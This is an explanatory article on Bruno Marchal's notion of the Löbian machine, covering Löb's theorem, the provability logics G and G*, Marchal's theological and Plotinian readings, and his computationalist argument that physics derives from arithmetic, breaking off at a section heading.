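# The Löbian machine: Bruno Marchal's term for a universal machine that knows it is universal

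## What a Löbian machine is and the theorem behind it

A Löbian machine is a program that proves theorems of arithmetic, including some about itself. More exactly, it is a universal machine (one that can carry out any computation, given a program for it) that also proves Löb's formula about its own provability. The formula is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the underlying theorem in 1955. The standard example is a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axiomatic theory of the whole numbers.

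The term comes from Bruno Marchal, a Belgian logician at the IRIDIA laboratory in Brussels, whose 1998 thesis at Lille centred on an "interview" with such a machine. *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal, 2023) describes how the thesis came about. Since the thesis, Marchal has explained and defended the idea largely on the everything-list, an internet forum for theories on which every possible world exists. Marchal reads the logic of the machine as a theology and argues that physics follows from it. Those claims are contentious, but the mathematics behind them predates Marchal's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, also drew its "Löbian obstacle" from Löb's theorem, but the obstacle is a problem about agents trusting their successors, not a kind of machine.

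An axiomatic theory consists of starting sentences and rules of inference. A program can apply the rules mechanically and eventually print every theorem. Marchal (2005), in *Lobian Machine*, calls the theory a machine because he identifies it with that program. "Peano arithmetic proves p" and "the machine eventually prints p" then state the same fact.

### Provability as arithmetic

In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, which made "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" a relation between two numbers that a program can check. Logicians write □p for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of p". Marchal writes Bp instead and reads it as "the machine believes p", where believing p means only asserting p. If ⊥ stands for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ means that the machine is consistent.

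Sentences of the form "some number passes such-and-such a mechanical check" are called Σ1 sentences, and □p is one of them, the check being whether the number codes a proof of p. If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search will find the number, and a record of the successful check is as good as a proof. Even very weak theories therefore prove every true Σ1 sentence. (A false one gives the search nothing to find, and it runs forever.)

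"Program e, run on input n, stops with output m" is a Σ1 sentence, so a machine that prints all the true Σ1 sentences prints the results of all computations. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) therefore counts a theorem prover as universal if it proves every true Σ1 sentence.

The other ingredient is self-reference, which comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property A of numbers that the language of arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence k for which the machine proves that k holds exactly when k's code number has property A. To construct k, let T(x) mean that putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code number has property A. T is itself a formula, so it has a code m. T(m) then means that putting m into the formula with code m gives a sentence whose code number has property A. That formula is T, so the resulting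 sentence is T(m) itself, and T(m) is the required k.

To get anything out of such sentences, □ has to behave like provability. Three conditions are enough:

1. If the machine proves p, it proves □p.
2. The machine proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
3. The machine proves □p → □□p.

*A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) traces the first two conditions to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and says Löb introduced the third. The first is easy, since a proof of p has a code number and the machine can reproduce the check on it. For the second, the machine only has to show that a proof of p → q, followed by a proof of p and one more line, is a proof of q. The third takes the most work, because the machine has to prove that the first condition is true of itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, says this takes "about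 a dozen pages of tedious tinkering", which it omits.

Predicates other than provability can also satisfy these three conditions. The same chapter gives "x is the code of a sentence" as an example in an exercise. So when a definition requires a machine to prove some formula about □, it matters that □ is the machine's own provability, because almost any machine would meet the requirement if □ only meant "is the code of a sentence".

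### Löb's theorem

Gödel used the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. The answer isn't obvious, because the sentence could be true and provable or false and unprovable, and either would fit its own description. Löb showed that it is provable, which follows from a much more general theorem: if the machine proves □p → p, then it proves p.

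The sentence □p → p means "if I prove p, then p is true". Löb's theorem is surprising because it shows that a sound machine can prove this sentence only for those p that it also proves, even though the sentence is true for every p.

Marchal explains the argument with a story adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan's puzzles. A student is dreading an exam. A teacher whom the student trusts explains that believing in passing would be enough to pass, but the student does not believe they will pass. The teacher recommends a trip to an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. There, a priestess tells the student, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will pass."

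The student has no more reason to trust the priestess than to expect a pass, but can reason as follows. Suppose I come to believe that she is a knight. Then I will believe what she told me. I will also believe that I believe she is a knight, so I will believe that I am going to pass. By what my teacher told me, I will then pass. So if I believe she is a knight, I pass. That is exactly what she said, so she is a knight. Now that the student believes she is a knight, the student also believes that they will pass.

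A machine can do without the island, because the diagonal lemma supplies the priestess's sentence: a k for which the machine proves k ↔ (□k → p). Assume that the machine proves □p → p. It then proves each of these lines in turn:

1. k ↔ (□k → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. k → (□k → p), which is half of line 1.
3. □(k → (□k → p)), from line 2 by the first condition.
4. □k → □(□k → p), from line 3 by the second condition.
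5. □k → (□□k → □p), from line 4 by the second condition again.
6. □k → □□k, which is the third condition.
7. □k → □p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □p → p, the assumption.
9. □k → p, from lines 7 and 8.
10. k, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □k, from line 10 by the first condition.
12. p, from lines 9 and 11.

The assumption enters only at line 8. Everything up to line 7 is available for any p whatever, and this lets the machine prove a version of the theorem about itself. From line 7 it gets (□p → p) → (□k → p), which by line 1 is the same as (□p → p) → k. The first two conditions turn that into □(□p → p) → □k, and line 7 then gives

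□(□p → p) → □p.

This is Löb's formula, a sentence of arithmetic that the machine itself proves for every p. Löb's theorem is a fact about the machine, which we can establish from outside.

Marchal credits the logician Rohit Parikh with calling such a machine "modest", since it proves □p → p only when it also proves p. Marchal also describes the theorem as a kind of placebo effect, because whoever convinces the machine of □p → p has thereby convinced it of p. But if we add the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves p, then p" to Peano arithmetic, the enlarged theory need not prove p, because the axiom concerns only what the original theory proves. Löb's theorem applies when □ also covers proofs that use the new axiom. The student meets this condition because the beliefs that □ describes include the student's trust in the teacher.

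Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when p is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, which means that the machine is consistent. If the machine proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent. A consistent machine that meets the three conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency. The machine can, however, prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, the contrapositive of Löb's formula with ⊥ for p, which means that if the machine is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.

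Kurahashi points out that "the theory is consistent" can be translated into arithmetic in several ways: ⊥ has no proof, no formula has a proof alongside its negation, or at least one formula has no proof. The three derivability conditions imply that the theory cannot prove the first version, or the second, which implies the first. Kurahashi shows that they do not by themselves imply this for the third, which is the version Gödel originally stated. The distinction makes no difference for the ordinary provability predicate of Peano arithmetic, but to be definite, the sentence the machine cannot prove is always ¬□⊥ here.

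### Three wordings of the definition

Marchal has defined the Löbian machine in more than one way. The 2004 paper calls a machine that meets the three conditions modest, or Löbian, if it believes every instance of Löb's formula. In *Key Post 1, toward Church Thesis and Lobian machine*, Marchal (2007) defines it as "a universal machine knowing that she is universal", adding that "knowing" has a very weak and technical sense here. A third definition explains that sense by saying that the machine has enough induction axioms to prove p → □p for every Σ1 sentence p. The substance of this definition is already in the 2004 paper.

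The last of these is the easiest to test. A theorem prover is universal if it proves every true Σ1 sentence, in other words if p → □p is *true* for each Σ1 sentence p. It "knows" that it is universal if it *proves* p → □p for each of them. This doesn't involve awareness, because Marchal uses "know" to mean believe correctly and "believe" to mean assert.

Robinson arithmetic shows that a machine can be universal without being able to prove that it is. It has seven axioms. Three say that zero is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that every number except zero is a successor. Two more define addition, and two define multiplication. It lacks induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers. Even without induction, Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence,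 so it is universal.

Robinson arithmetic is weak at proving general statements. It proves 0 + 5 = 5, 0 + 6 = 6 and every other such case, but it does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. p → □p is also a general statement, because the machine has to show that if *some* number passes the check, no matter which, then a proof exists. The proof gets longer as the number gets larger, so the natural argument uses induction, which Robinson arithmetic lacks. *The Unprovability of Consistency* reports the same difference for the key step in Gödel's own argument, "if the theory is consistent, it does not prove the Gödel sentence". Peano arithmetic proves this step about itself, but Robinson arithmetic does not.

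Peano arithmetic, which has induction for every formula of its language, proves p → □p for every Σ1 sentence p. Induction for Σ1 formulas alone is enough, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) describes the formal proof in that fragment, called IΣ1, as fairly straightforward, if laborious. Peano arithmetic also proves, for each Σ1 sentence p, that if p is true then Robinson arithmetic proves p, a result Kurahashi attributes to Solomon Feferman. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove the universality of the weaker Robinson arithmetic, which Robinson arithmetic in general cannot prove itself.

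One wording implies the other, but the converse can fail, which is awkward for Marchal. A machine that proves p → □p for all Σ1 sentences also proves □p → □□p, because □p is itself a Σ1 sentence. That is the third condition, and with the other two it yields Löb's formula. In the other direction, Kurahashi constructs formulas over Peano arithmetic that meet all three conditions while p → □p is unprovable for some Σ1 sentence. These formulas are artificial, so one might dismiss them, but the question is unsettled for some natural theories.

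They are the bounded arithmetics, which logicians designed to mirror feasible computation. The theory IΔ0+Ω1 allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, and adds an axiom that lets numbers grow faster than any polynomial but not exponentially. This limit matters because the obvious proof that a large number passes a check may have a code exponentially larger than the number, and the theory cannot prove that such a large code exists. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, note that this theory and Samuel Buss's closely related S¹₂ both satisfy Löb's logic, which means that both theories prove every instance of his formula. Both are also universal, so by the 2004 wording they are Löbian machines.

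Nobody knows whether IΔ0+Ω1 is Löbian by the Σ1 wording. Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993), in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic*, explain that if the theory proved p → □p for all Σ1 formulas, including those with free variables, then NP would equal co-NP. This would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short, checkable certificates, the "no" answers have them too, which would be a startling discovery in complexity theory. But Marchal's wording covers only *sentences*, which have no free variables. Berarducci and Verbrugge could not rule out that the theory proves p → □p for all Σ1 sentences, even assuming that NP and co-NP differ. A proof that it does would also have settled which modal logic describes provability in the theory. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) still listed that problem, for theories of this kind,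 as a long-standing open question.

The wordings may therefore give different results for some theories, and whether they do in the most natural case is an open problem. Adding an axiom that exponentials always exist gives the theory IΔ0+exp, which does prove p → □p for Σ1 sentences, so the difficulty disappears. Marchal also holds that induction for bounded formulas is not enough for a machine to be Löbian unless exponentiation is added. This suggests using the Σ1 wording as the working definition, especially since Marchal's derivation of physics uses p → □p directly. Every wording gives the same result for the examples Marchal relies on, Peano arithmetic and the standard set theory ZF.

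### Clark's objection and the private label

John Clark, another contributor to the everything-list, thinks the notion is empty. Clark (2019), in *Observation versus assumption*, argues that anyone could recognise a magic carpet, even though nobody can build one, but that Marchal has given no hint of how to build a Löbian machine or tell it from any other. Turing, he says, gave complete instructions for his machines. Clark adds that, judging by Google results, nobody but Marchal uses the concept.

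Marchal answers the point about construction with an example, a Turing machine programmed to run a theorem prover for Peano arithmetic or ZF. Anyone who can build a Turing machine can build this, since it is a special case. Marchal also cites Robert Boyer and J Moore's theorem prover as an existing example. Marchal concedes that nobody can recognise Löbian machines in general. We can recognise particular cases such as Peano arithmetic, but no algorithm sorts all machines into Löbian and non-Löbian.

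Marchal is right on both points, but neither weakens the concept. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides any non-trivial question about what programs compute. It is easy to check whether a table of instructions describes a Turing machine, but no algorithm decides which tables describe *universal* ones, and nobody concludes that the universal Turing machine is an empty idea. We know that a given machine is universal because someone built it to be and proved that it is, and we know in the same way that a prover for Peano arithmetic is Löbian.

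Marchal's reply that the Löbian machine is "a key chapter in mathematical logic" is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the name, which is not standard in the field. The three conditions, Löb's theorem and the provability of p → □p are textbook material. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the proof checker Lean 4. It also verifies Robert Solovay's theorem that a modal logic built on Löb's formula, Marchal's G, captures exactly what Peano arithmetic proves about its own provability. Logicians state such results for "sufficiently strong" theories, and Marchal says in his 2005 post that "Löbian machine" is a name for what others call "sufficiently rich" ones.

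The new name adds a way of speaking that describes a theory as someone who believes, knows and is modest, but none of the proofs need it. When a reader of the list asked in February 2006 for sources on the "Lobian Machine", Marchal (2006) recommended Löb's original article, Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* and Elliott Mendelson's logic textbook for the theorem. The only reference he gave for the machine itself was his own 2004 paper.

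## What the machine can prove about itself and what is only true of it

In 1976, Solovay proved that the logic G captures what a machine can prove about its own provability. A second logic, G*, captures everything that is true about that provability, including what the machine cannot prove. Marchal's theology concerns the difference between the two.

### G and G*

Formulas in both logics consist of letters (p, q and so on), the usual connectives, and □. An instance of a formula is the arithmetical sentence we get by replacing each letter with any arithmetical sentence and reading □ as the machine's own provability.

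The logic G has the tautologies of propositional logic as axioms, together with all formulas of these two forms:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

Its two rules are modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q) and necessitation (from p, infer □p). The third derivability condition, □p → □□p, need not be an axiom, since it follows from Löb's formula with p ∧ □p in place of p.

The axioms of G* are the theorems of G plus □p → p for every formula p, and its only rule of inference is modus ponens. Logicians now usually write GL for G, and GLS or S for G*.

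Solovay's first theorem is that G proves a formula exactly when the machine proves all its instances. The second is that G* proves a formula exactly when all its instances are true. The first theorem holds as long as the machine proves no false Σ1 sentence. The second needs full soundness, which means that everything the machine proves is true.

A consistent machine can still prove something false about itself. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem this machine is still consistent, yet it proves □⊥, the false statement that it is inconsistent. So □p → p fails for it when p is □⊥, and G* is the wrong logic for this machine. Saitou and Noguchi have verified in Lean which logics replace G* for the various kinds of unsound machine. Marchal interviews only machines that are right about themselves, and concedes that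 no constructive method can identify them once machines are at all complex.

Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) prove both theorems in *The Logic of Provability*. The hard part is to show that if G does not prove a formula, the machine fails to prove some instance of it. In that case there is a finite tree of worlds with the formula false at the root, where □p counts as true at a world if p is true at every world above it. Solovay defined a function that starts below the root and moves up to a world only when it finds a proof that it will not end up there. He then replaced each letter in the formula with the sentence "the function ends up at one of the worlds where this letter is true". With these sentences the machine can reproduce the pattern of the tree, and the formula that is false at the root becomes an instance the machine cannot prove. If the machine is sound, the function never moves,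 because coming to rest at any world in the tree would mean that the machine had proved a falsehood.

When a tree has only one world, nothing is above that world, so □⊥ is true there and ¬□⊥ is false. G therefore does not prove ¬□⊥. The same tree, with p false at its only world, shows that G does not prove □p → p. Both formulas belong to G*, because □p → p is one of its axioms and ¬□⊥ is equivalent to the instance □⊥ → ⊥. G does prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which is the contrapositive of Löb's formula with ⊥ for p, though the machine can prove neither ¬□⊥ nor ¬□¬□⊥ separately.

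Why does G* drop necessitation? Marchal (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, sets this as an exercise. With the rule back in place, G* would prove:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, an axiom.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, which is Löb's formula.
4. □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊥, from lines 1 and 4.

Marchal (2016) points out that no consistent logic can have □p → p, necessitation and Löb's formula together. G lacks □p → p, G* lacks necessitation, and S4, a standard logic of knowledge, lacks Löb's formula.

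### The machine's theology

Marchal defines theology as "all true but non communicable propositions", where a machine communicates only what it proves. By this definition, ¬□⊥ is part of the machine's theology. The same paper also calls the whole of G* theology, and G science, labels to be taken "with some grain of salt". He chose the religious word because the machine cannot define truth about itself in its own language, and almost all religious traditions hold that God cannot be named. In *Computationalism and Greek Theology* (Marchal, 2006), he adds that the word was Plato's and lost its original meaning around 500 AD.

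The term "non communicable" overstates the limit. G* is decidable, so a program can list this theology, and the set theory ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Marchal accepts that a stronger machine can prove the theology of a weaker one. Saitou and Noguchi verify that a formula belongs to G* exactly when G proves that it follows from □B → B for each □B occurring in it. The machine can therefore prove each of these truths on the condition that it is right about a few specified sentences, and it lacks only a proof of that condition.

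Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, disputes the usual description of the main example, consistency. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that for Hilbert consistency was an infinite series of statements, "derivation D contains no contradiction", one for each D, rather than a single sentence. Proving the series requires an operation that turns any D into a proof that D is free of contradictions, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov supplies both for Peano arithmetic and formalises the argument inside it.

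The operation relies on partial definitions of truth, which *Provability of Consistency* (2026) sets out. Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences up to complexity n. Any one derivation contains only sentences up to some complexity n, so Peano arithmetic can prove that every line of it is true and that 0 = 1 is not.

¬□⊥ is still not a theorem of G. Write C(x) for "x does not code a proof of ⊥", so that ¬□⊥ is ∀x C(x). Peano arithmetic proves ∀x □C(x), meaning that for every x there is a proof of C(x). To derive ∀x C(x) from this, it would need □C(x) → C(x), which is soundness again. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the same C(x) to show that "each instance is provable" does not imply "the generalisation is provable". Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, agrees that the single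 sentence is the stronger of the two, and concludes that its unprovability does not make consistency unprovable.

The series may be worth little as a consistency proof. According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), which credits the result to Ignjatović, a theory T proves the consistency of a theory W in Artemov's sense exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, so is W". When T and W are both Peano arithmetic, this condition is a tautology. Even the machine above that proves □⊥ about itself proves its own consistency as a series. Artemov has a case against the English sentence "Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency", but Marchal's theology depends on the consistency formula, which Peano arithmetic still cannot prove.

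### The knower

Marchal uses "know" to mean "believe correctly", following a definition that Theaetetus offers Socrates in Plato's *Theaetetus*, though Socrates is not satisfied with it. In symbols, the machine knows p when □p ∧ p.

For a sound machine, adding the conjunct p to □p does not change which sentences the machine knows, because everything it proves is true. G* therefore proves □p ↔ (□p ∧ p). The right-to-left direction is a tautology, and the left-to-right direction follows from □p → p. G does not prove the equivalence, because it would then also prove □p → p.

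"Provable" and "provable and true" apply to the same sentences, but they are not interchangeable inside a further □, because replacing one with the other can turn a sentence the machine proves into one it cannot. For example, the machine proves (□⊥ ∧ ⊥) → ⊥, which is a tautology, but it does not prove □⊥ → ⊥, since this states its own consistency.

The knower therefore obeys a different logic. Whatever it knows is true, by definition. Necessitation also holds: if the machine proves p it proves □p, and hence □p ∧ p. By the argument above, Löb's formula must go. What remains is S4 with one additional axiom, named after the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, in which □ now means "provable and true":

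□(□(p → □p) → p) → p

Marchal calls it "rather ugly". *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) credits the result to Kuznetsov and Muravitsky, Goldblatt, and Boolos. The logic, S4Grz, is the same whether one starts from G or from G*. So the machine can prove everything that is true of the knower, at least as far as these formulas can express it.

Marchal also reads the new axiom as introducing a kind of irreversible time, because finite partial orders are models of S4Grz, and in such an order no path returns to a world it has left. But the worlds are devices for testing formulas, and the mathematics does not describe a machine passing through them one after another.

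The machine can express □p ∧ p for any particular p, but it has no general predicate for "x is the code of a sentence I know". Marchal shows this with an argument due to David Kaplan and Richard Montague. Suppose there were such a predicate K(x). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence k for which the machine proves k ↔ ¬K(k). Knowledge implies truth, so K(k) implies k, which in turn implies ¬K(k). So ¬K(k) must hold, and therefore k holds too. But the machine has now proved k, so it knows k, and K(k) holds, which is a contradiction.

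The undefinability of the machine's knowledge is weaker than that of truth. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences. The formula "x is provable" does pick out the sentences a sound machine knows, because it knows exactly the sentences it proves, but the machine cannot prove that this is the right formula. Marchal says that the machine's "soul" is a machine, but that this fact belongs to G* and not to G. He concludes that the knower cannot identify itself with any machine that someone could describe to it, and suggests that this may explain why people are reluctant to bet on an artificial brain.

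### Eight hypostases

In *Arithmetical Plotinus* (Marchal, 2006) he matches these formulas with the metaphysics of Plotinus, the third-century Platonist. Plotinus held that there are three primary hypostases, or fundamental realities: the One, the Intellect and the Soul. Marchal adds two further formulas by including ◇p, that is, by requiring p to be consistent with what the machine proves. (Given □p, this amounts to requiring that the machine itself is consistent.)

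| Formula | Marchal's reading | Counterpart in Plotinus | Logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | truth | the One | 1 |
| □p | belief | the Intellect | 2 |
| □p ∧ p | knowledge | the Soul | 1 |
| □p ∧ ◇p | a bet | secondary, linked to matter | 2 |
| □p ∧ ◇p ∧ p | a correct bet | secondary, linked to matter | 2 |

The total of eight comes from evaluating each formula in both G, which covers what the machine can prove, and G*, which covers what is true, and counting the distinct results. Plain p gives the same result in both because it contains no □, and so does the knower. The results differ for □p and for the last two formulas. When p is ⊤, those last two both reduce to ◇⊤, the machine's consistency, which G* proves and G does not.

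The exact number isn't important. Marchal's 2004 paper omits p and □p, adds versions of G and G* for Σ1 sentences, and counts ten.

Marchal calls the interpretation "audacious". It fits the One best. For Plotinus, the One is beyond description and does not think. The machine likewise cannot define arithmetical truth, which does not think either. The other parallels are looser. In Plotinus, the Intellect comes from the One and the Soul from the Intellect, whereas □p ∧ p only joins two formulas with "and". Marchal also grants that Plotinus would not have described the secondary hypostases this way.

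### From formula to person

Marchal's talk abstract explains "hypostases" as a "general notion of 'person'", and he identifies the knower with the first person. In February 2016 Brent Meeker, another contributor to the everything-list, asked why the non-equivalence of these formulas should be "anything more than a difference of description". Marchal answered that they obey different logics, and that □p ∧ p is not just another description, because the machine's language has no predicate for it. The language does have a predicate for □p ∧ ◇⊤, and he allowed that Meeker might call the difference in that case one of description, but said it was still enough to give a different logic.

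A formula needs more than its own logic to represent a person's point of view. For example, □p ∧ ◇◇⊤ adds to □p that the machine's consistency is itself consistent with what it proves. G* proves this formula equivalent to □p, but G does not. The two formulas also obey different logics, since G proves □⊤ but not ◇◇⊤. The same construction works with ◇◇◇⊤ and so on without end, and presumably nobody would count each resulting formula as a new point of view. Solovay's theorems don't determine the choice of these five formulas, which comes from Plato and Plotinus.

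The point about definability is a better answer, but it applies only to the formulas that include a bare p, and Marchal added the truth of p to those himself. Any operator joined to p by "and" will apply only to truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that formal provability and knowledge obey such different principles that it "seems misguided" to combine them in one modal system. Marchal avoids the crude version of this mistake because he defines knowledge from provability and doesn't equate them. Still, obeying the laws of knowledge is at most a necessary condition for being a knower. The machine does nothing extra when p is true as well as proved. So □p ∧ p looks more like an outside description of a theorem prover than like a first person, though it shares some interesting features with one.

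### Whether a machine can know which machine it is

Marchal also concludes that no machine can know which machine it is. Logicians have studied this question by treating knowledge as a primitive operator K, and *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) summarises the results. The setting is epistemic arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic plus K and the S4 principles for K. The machine knows one of these principles, Kp → p, so it knows that it is truthful.

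William Reinhardt showed that such a machine cannot know its own program. He formalised knowing one's own program as the claim that, for each property φ, there is a program e such that the machine *knows* that e lists exactly the numbers the machine knows to have φ. This claim contradicts epistemic arithmetic. Reinhardt conjectured that a weaker claim is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, in which the machine knows that *some* program does this without knowing which. Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture.

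Alexander worked out the other side of this tradeoff. His machine is truthful without knowing that it is, and it can know its own code exactly. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code, to construct a program n that lists the consequences of certain axioms. One of those axioms states that program n lists what the machine knows.

This fits Marchal's two descriptions of Peano arithmetic fairly well. The believer □p is like Alexander's machine. Its □ is defined from the program's own code, so it is clear which machine it is, but the machine cannot prove that it is sound. The knower □p ∧ p is like Reinhardt's machine. It knows that what it knows is true, because (□p ∧ p) → p is a tautology, and so it cannot know its code. Marchal's 2016 claim that "No machine can know which machine she is" is therefore right for the knower but too broad for machines in general.

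His claim that the knower cannot know itself to be a machine *at all* also holds for Peano arithmetic. Let φ(x) be "program x never stops". Peano arithmetic proves that no program lists all the x for which φ(x) is true. It also proves that if it were inconsistent, it would prove φ(x) for every x, so the cases it knows, meaning those both provable and true, would be exactly the true ones. If it could prove that some program lists the cases it knows, it could therefore prove its own consistency.

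Carlson's result, however, shows that a truthful machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is some machine or other, if K is a primitive notion. Marchal's stronger conclusion therefore depends on the definition of knowledge from the *Theaetetus*, □p ∧ p, and someone who rejects that definition has no reason to accept the conclusion.

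## Marchal's derivation of physics and the objections to it

Marchal's case that physics follows from the logic of machines has an informal part, which consists of thought experiments about copying people, and a formal part, which uses G and G*. Both start from a hypothesis he calls comp (short for computationalism, or digital mechanism), which he assumes without arguing that it is true. Comp consists of three claims. The first is that there is some level of detail at which a doctor could replace your brain with a digital computer without your noticing any change. The "brain" here can include as much of the surroundings as necessary, provided a computer can simulate it all. The second is that Church's thesis is true, so all universal machines can compute the same functions. The third is that sentences of arithmetic are true or false whether or not anyone thinks about them.

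### The Universal Dovetailer Argument

Suppose a machine in Brussels scans a traveller, destroys the original and sends the data to Washington and Moscow, where other machines build copies. Under comp, the traveller survives. An onlooker can predict everything, but the traveller cannot predict which city they will find themselves in, because each copy's diary will mention only one. Marchal suggests a probability of ½ for each city. He argues that the odds stay the same if one copy appears years after the other, if the original stays alive in Brussels and counts as one of the copies, or if a city is only a simulation, since the traveller could not detect any of this from the inside.

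A universal dovetailer is a program that runs every program a few steps at a time, so that those that never stop do not hold up the rest. It reaches the traveller's current state infinitely often, followed by every continuation a computer can produce. If a dovetailer is running somewhere in the universe, even a prediction about a dropped pen must take all those continuations into account. Physics then becomes a measure on the continuations, a way of weighting them. The eighth and last step removes the physical universe. True Σ1 sentences already describe every computation, so Marchal takes arithmetic itself to be the dovetailer.

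The ½ in the duplication step comes from the symmetry between the two cities, and the dovetailer has no such symmetry. In some continuations the pen turns into a bird, and nothing so far shows that these are rare. Marchal leaves the measure undefined at this point. Standish (2016) proposes one in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. He gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and defines the measure of a computation's first k steps as the total weight of all programs that ever carry them out. A universal dovetailer carries out everything, so it adds the same amount to every computation, and any differences must come from programs that run only some computations.

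### A universe too small for the dovetailer

One can escape the argument up to this point by saying that the universe is too small or short-lived to run much of a dovetailer. Marchal calls this move ad hoc but admits it is logically possible, and the eighth step is meant to block it. That step relies on an argument he published in 1988, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin published in another form a year later.

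In Marchal's version, as Standish describes it, a glass plate holds a network of artificial neurons that signal to each other with light, and the network computes someone's conscious experience. A camera films the network. We then cut the links between the neurons and project the film onto the plate, so that every neuron fires as before. The plate now contributes nothing, so we can remove it and keep only the film. If consciousness depends on physical activity alone, the film is conscious, which seems absurd.

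The obvious objection is that a film doesn't compute anything, because it would run the same way whatever the input. Maudlin's version deals with this by attaching spare copies of the original machine, each ready to take over if the input had been different. The input is never different, so the copies never do anything. If consciousness depends on them anyway, disconnecting an idle machine could switch off someone's consciousness.

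This shows at most that comp conflicts with the view that consciousness depends on physical activity, and leaves open which to give up. Marchal keeps comp and gives up the primitive physical world, while Maudlin, by Marchal's account, tried to modify comp. One could also argue that idle parts matter, because what a device *would* do in other circumstances is part of what makes it a computer. Standish cites Colin Klein's objection that the machine that replays a recording is a kind of oracle machine, which looks up answers it has not computed. It may therefore be the wrong sort of machine to be conscious.

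Standish himself objects that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the spare copies are not idle, because the different inputs occur in other worlds. He concludes that the conflict arises only in a single, small universe. He still accepts Marchal's conclusion, because a multiverse contains all possible human experiences and so is large enough for the dovetailer argument to apply without the eighth step.

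I think this argument needs another premise. A multiverse could contain every experience, but in different proportions from the dovetailer's. If quantum physics supplies its own weights, the physical world still affects what people should expect.

### Interviewing the machine

The informal argument reduces physics to a measure but gives no way to calculate it. The Löbian machine is meant to make a calculation possible. In a July 2005 post, Marchal described the interview with the machine as the translation of the argument into mathematics. The interview produces only a logic of the propositions that have probability one, rather than the whole measure. Marchal can compare this logic with the corresponding logic in quantum mechanics.

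Marchal identifies a person with a set of beliefs. Arriving in Helsinki by teleporter adds the belief "I am in Helsinki", so a person's possible futures become the consistent extensions of a theory. Because "the dovetailer reaches this state" is a Σ1 sentence, he then restricts the propositional letters to Σ1 sentences by adding p → □p to G for each letter p. The formula cannot hold for every sentence, since substituting ¬□⊥ for p would contradict Gödel's second theorem.

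The logician Albert Visser proved the counterparts of Solovay's theorems for this restriction. The enlarged logic, which Marchal calls V, describes what the machine can prove when the letters stand for Σ1 sentences, and a companion logic, V*, describes what is true. Marchal treats p → □p as the translation of comp, but every Löbian machine proves it for Σ1 sentences whether or not anyone could survive a digital brain transplant. The mathematics therefore doesn't include the claim about survival, and only the informal argument connects the two.

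Marchal next defines probability one. If the machine proves p, then p holds in all of its consistent extensions. But if it has no consistent extensions, every statement holds in all of them, so even ⊥ would be certain. Marchal therefore also requires ◇p, which ensures that p holds in at least one extension. ■p stands for □p ∧ ◇p and is read as "p has probability one", and ◆p stands for ¬■¬p. p and ¬p can't both have probability one, because ■p includes □p, while ■¬p includes ◇¬p, which is equivalent to ¬□p.

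G does not prove the corresponding formula for the old box, □p → ◇p, since an inconsistent machine proves everything. Marchal writes that G* doesn't prove it either, but this is a slip. G* contains both □p → p and p → ◇p, and the formula follows from them. What Marchal really needs the new box for is p → ■◆p, which he calls the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation". V* proves it for each letter p:

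1. p → □p, the added axiom.
2. □p → □□p, a theorem of G.
3. □□p → □(□p ∨ ◇p), because □p implies □p ∨ ◇p.
4. p → □◆p, from lines 1 to 3, because □p ∨ ◇p is another way of writing ◆p.
5. ◇⊤, a theorem of G*.
6. p → ■◆p, from lines 4 and 5, because whatever a consistent machine proves is also consistent with what it proves.

The original provability operator □ cannot do this. □◇p implies that the machine proves its own consistency, so it is false for every p. However, the name suggests a closer link to physics than the formula has, since the formula contains no time, energy or complex numbers.

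### Goldblatt's translation

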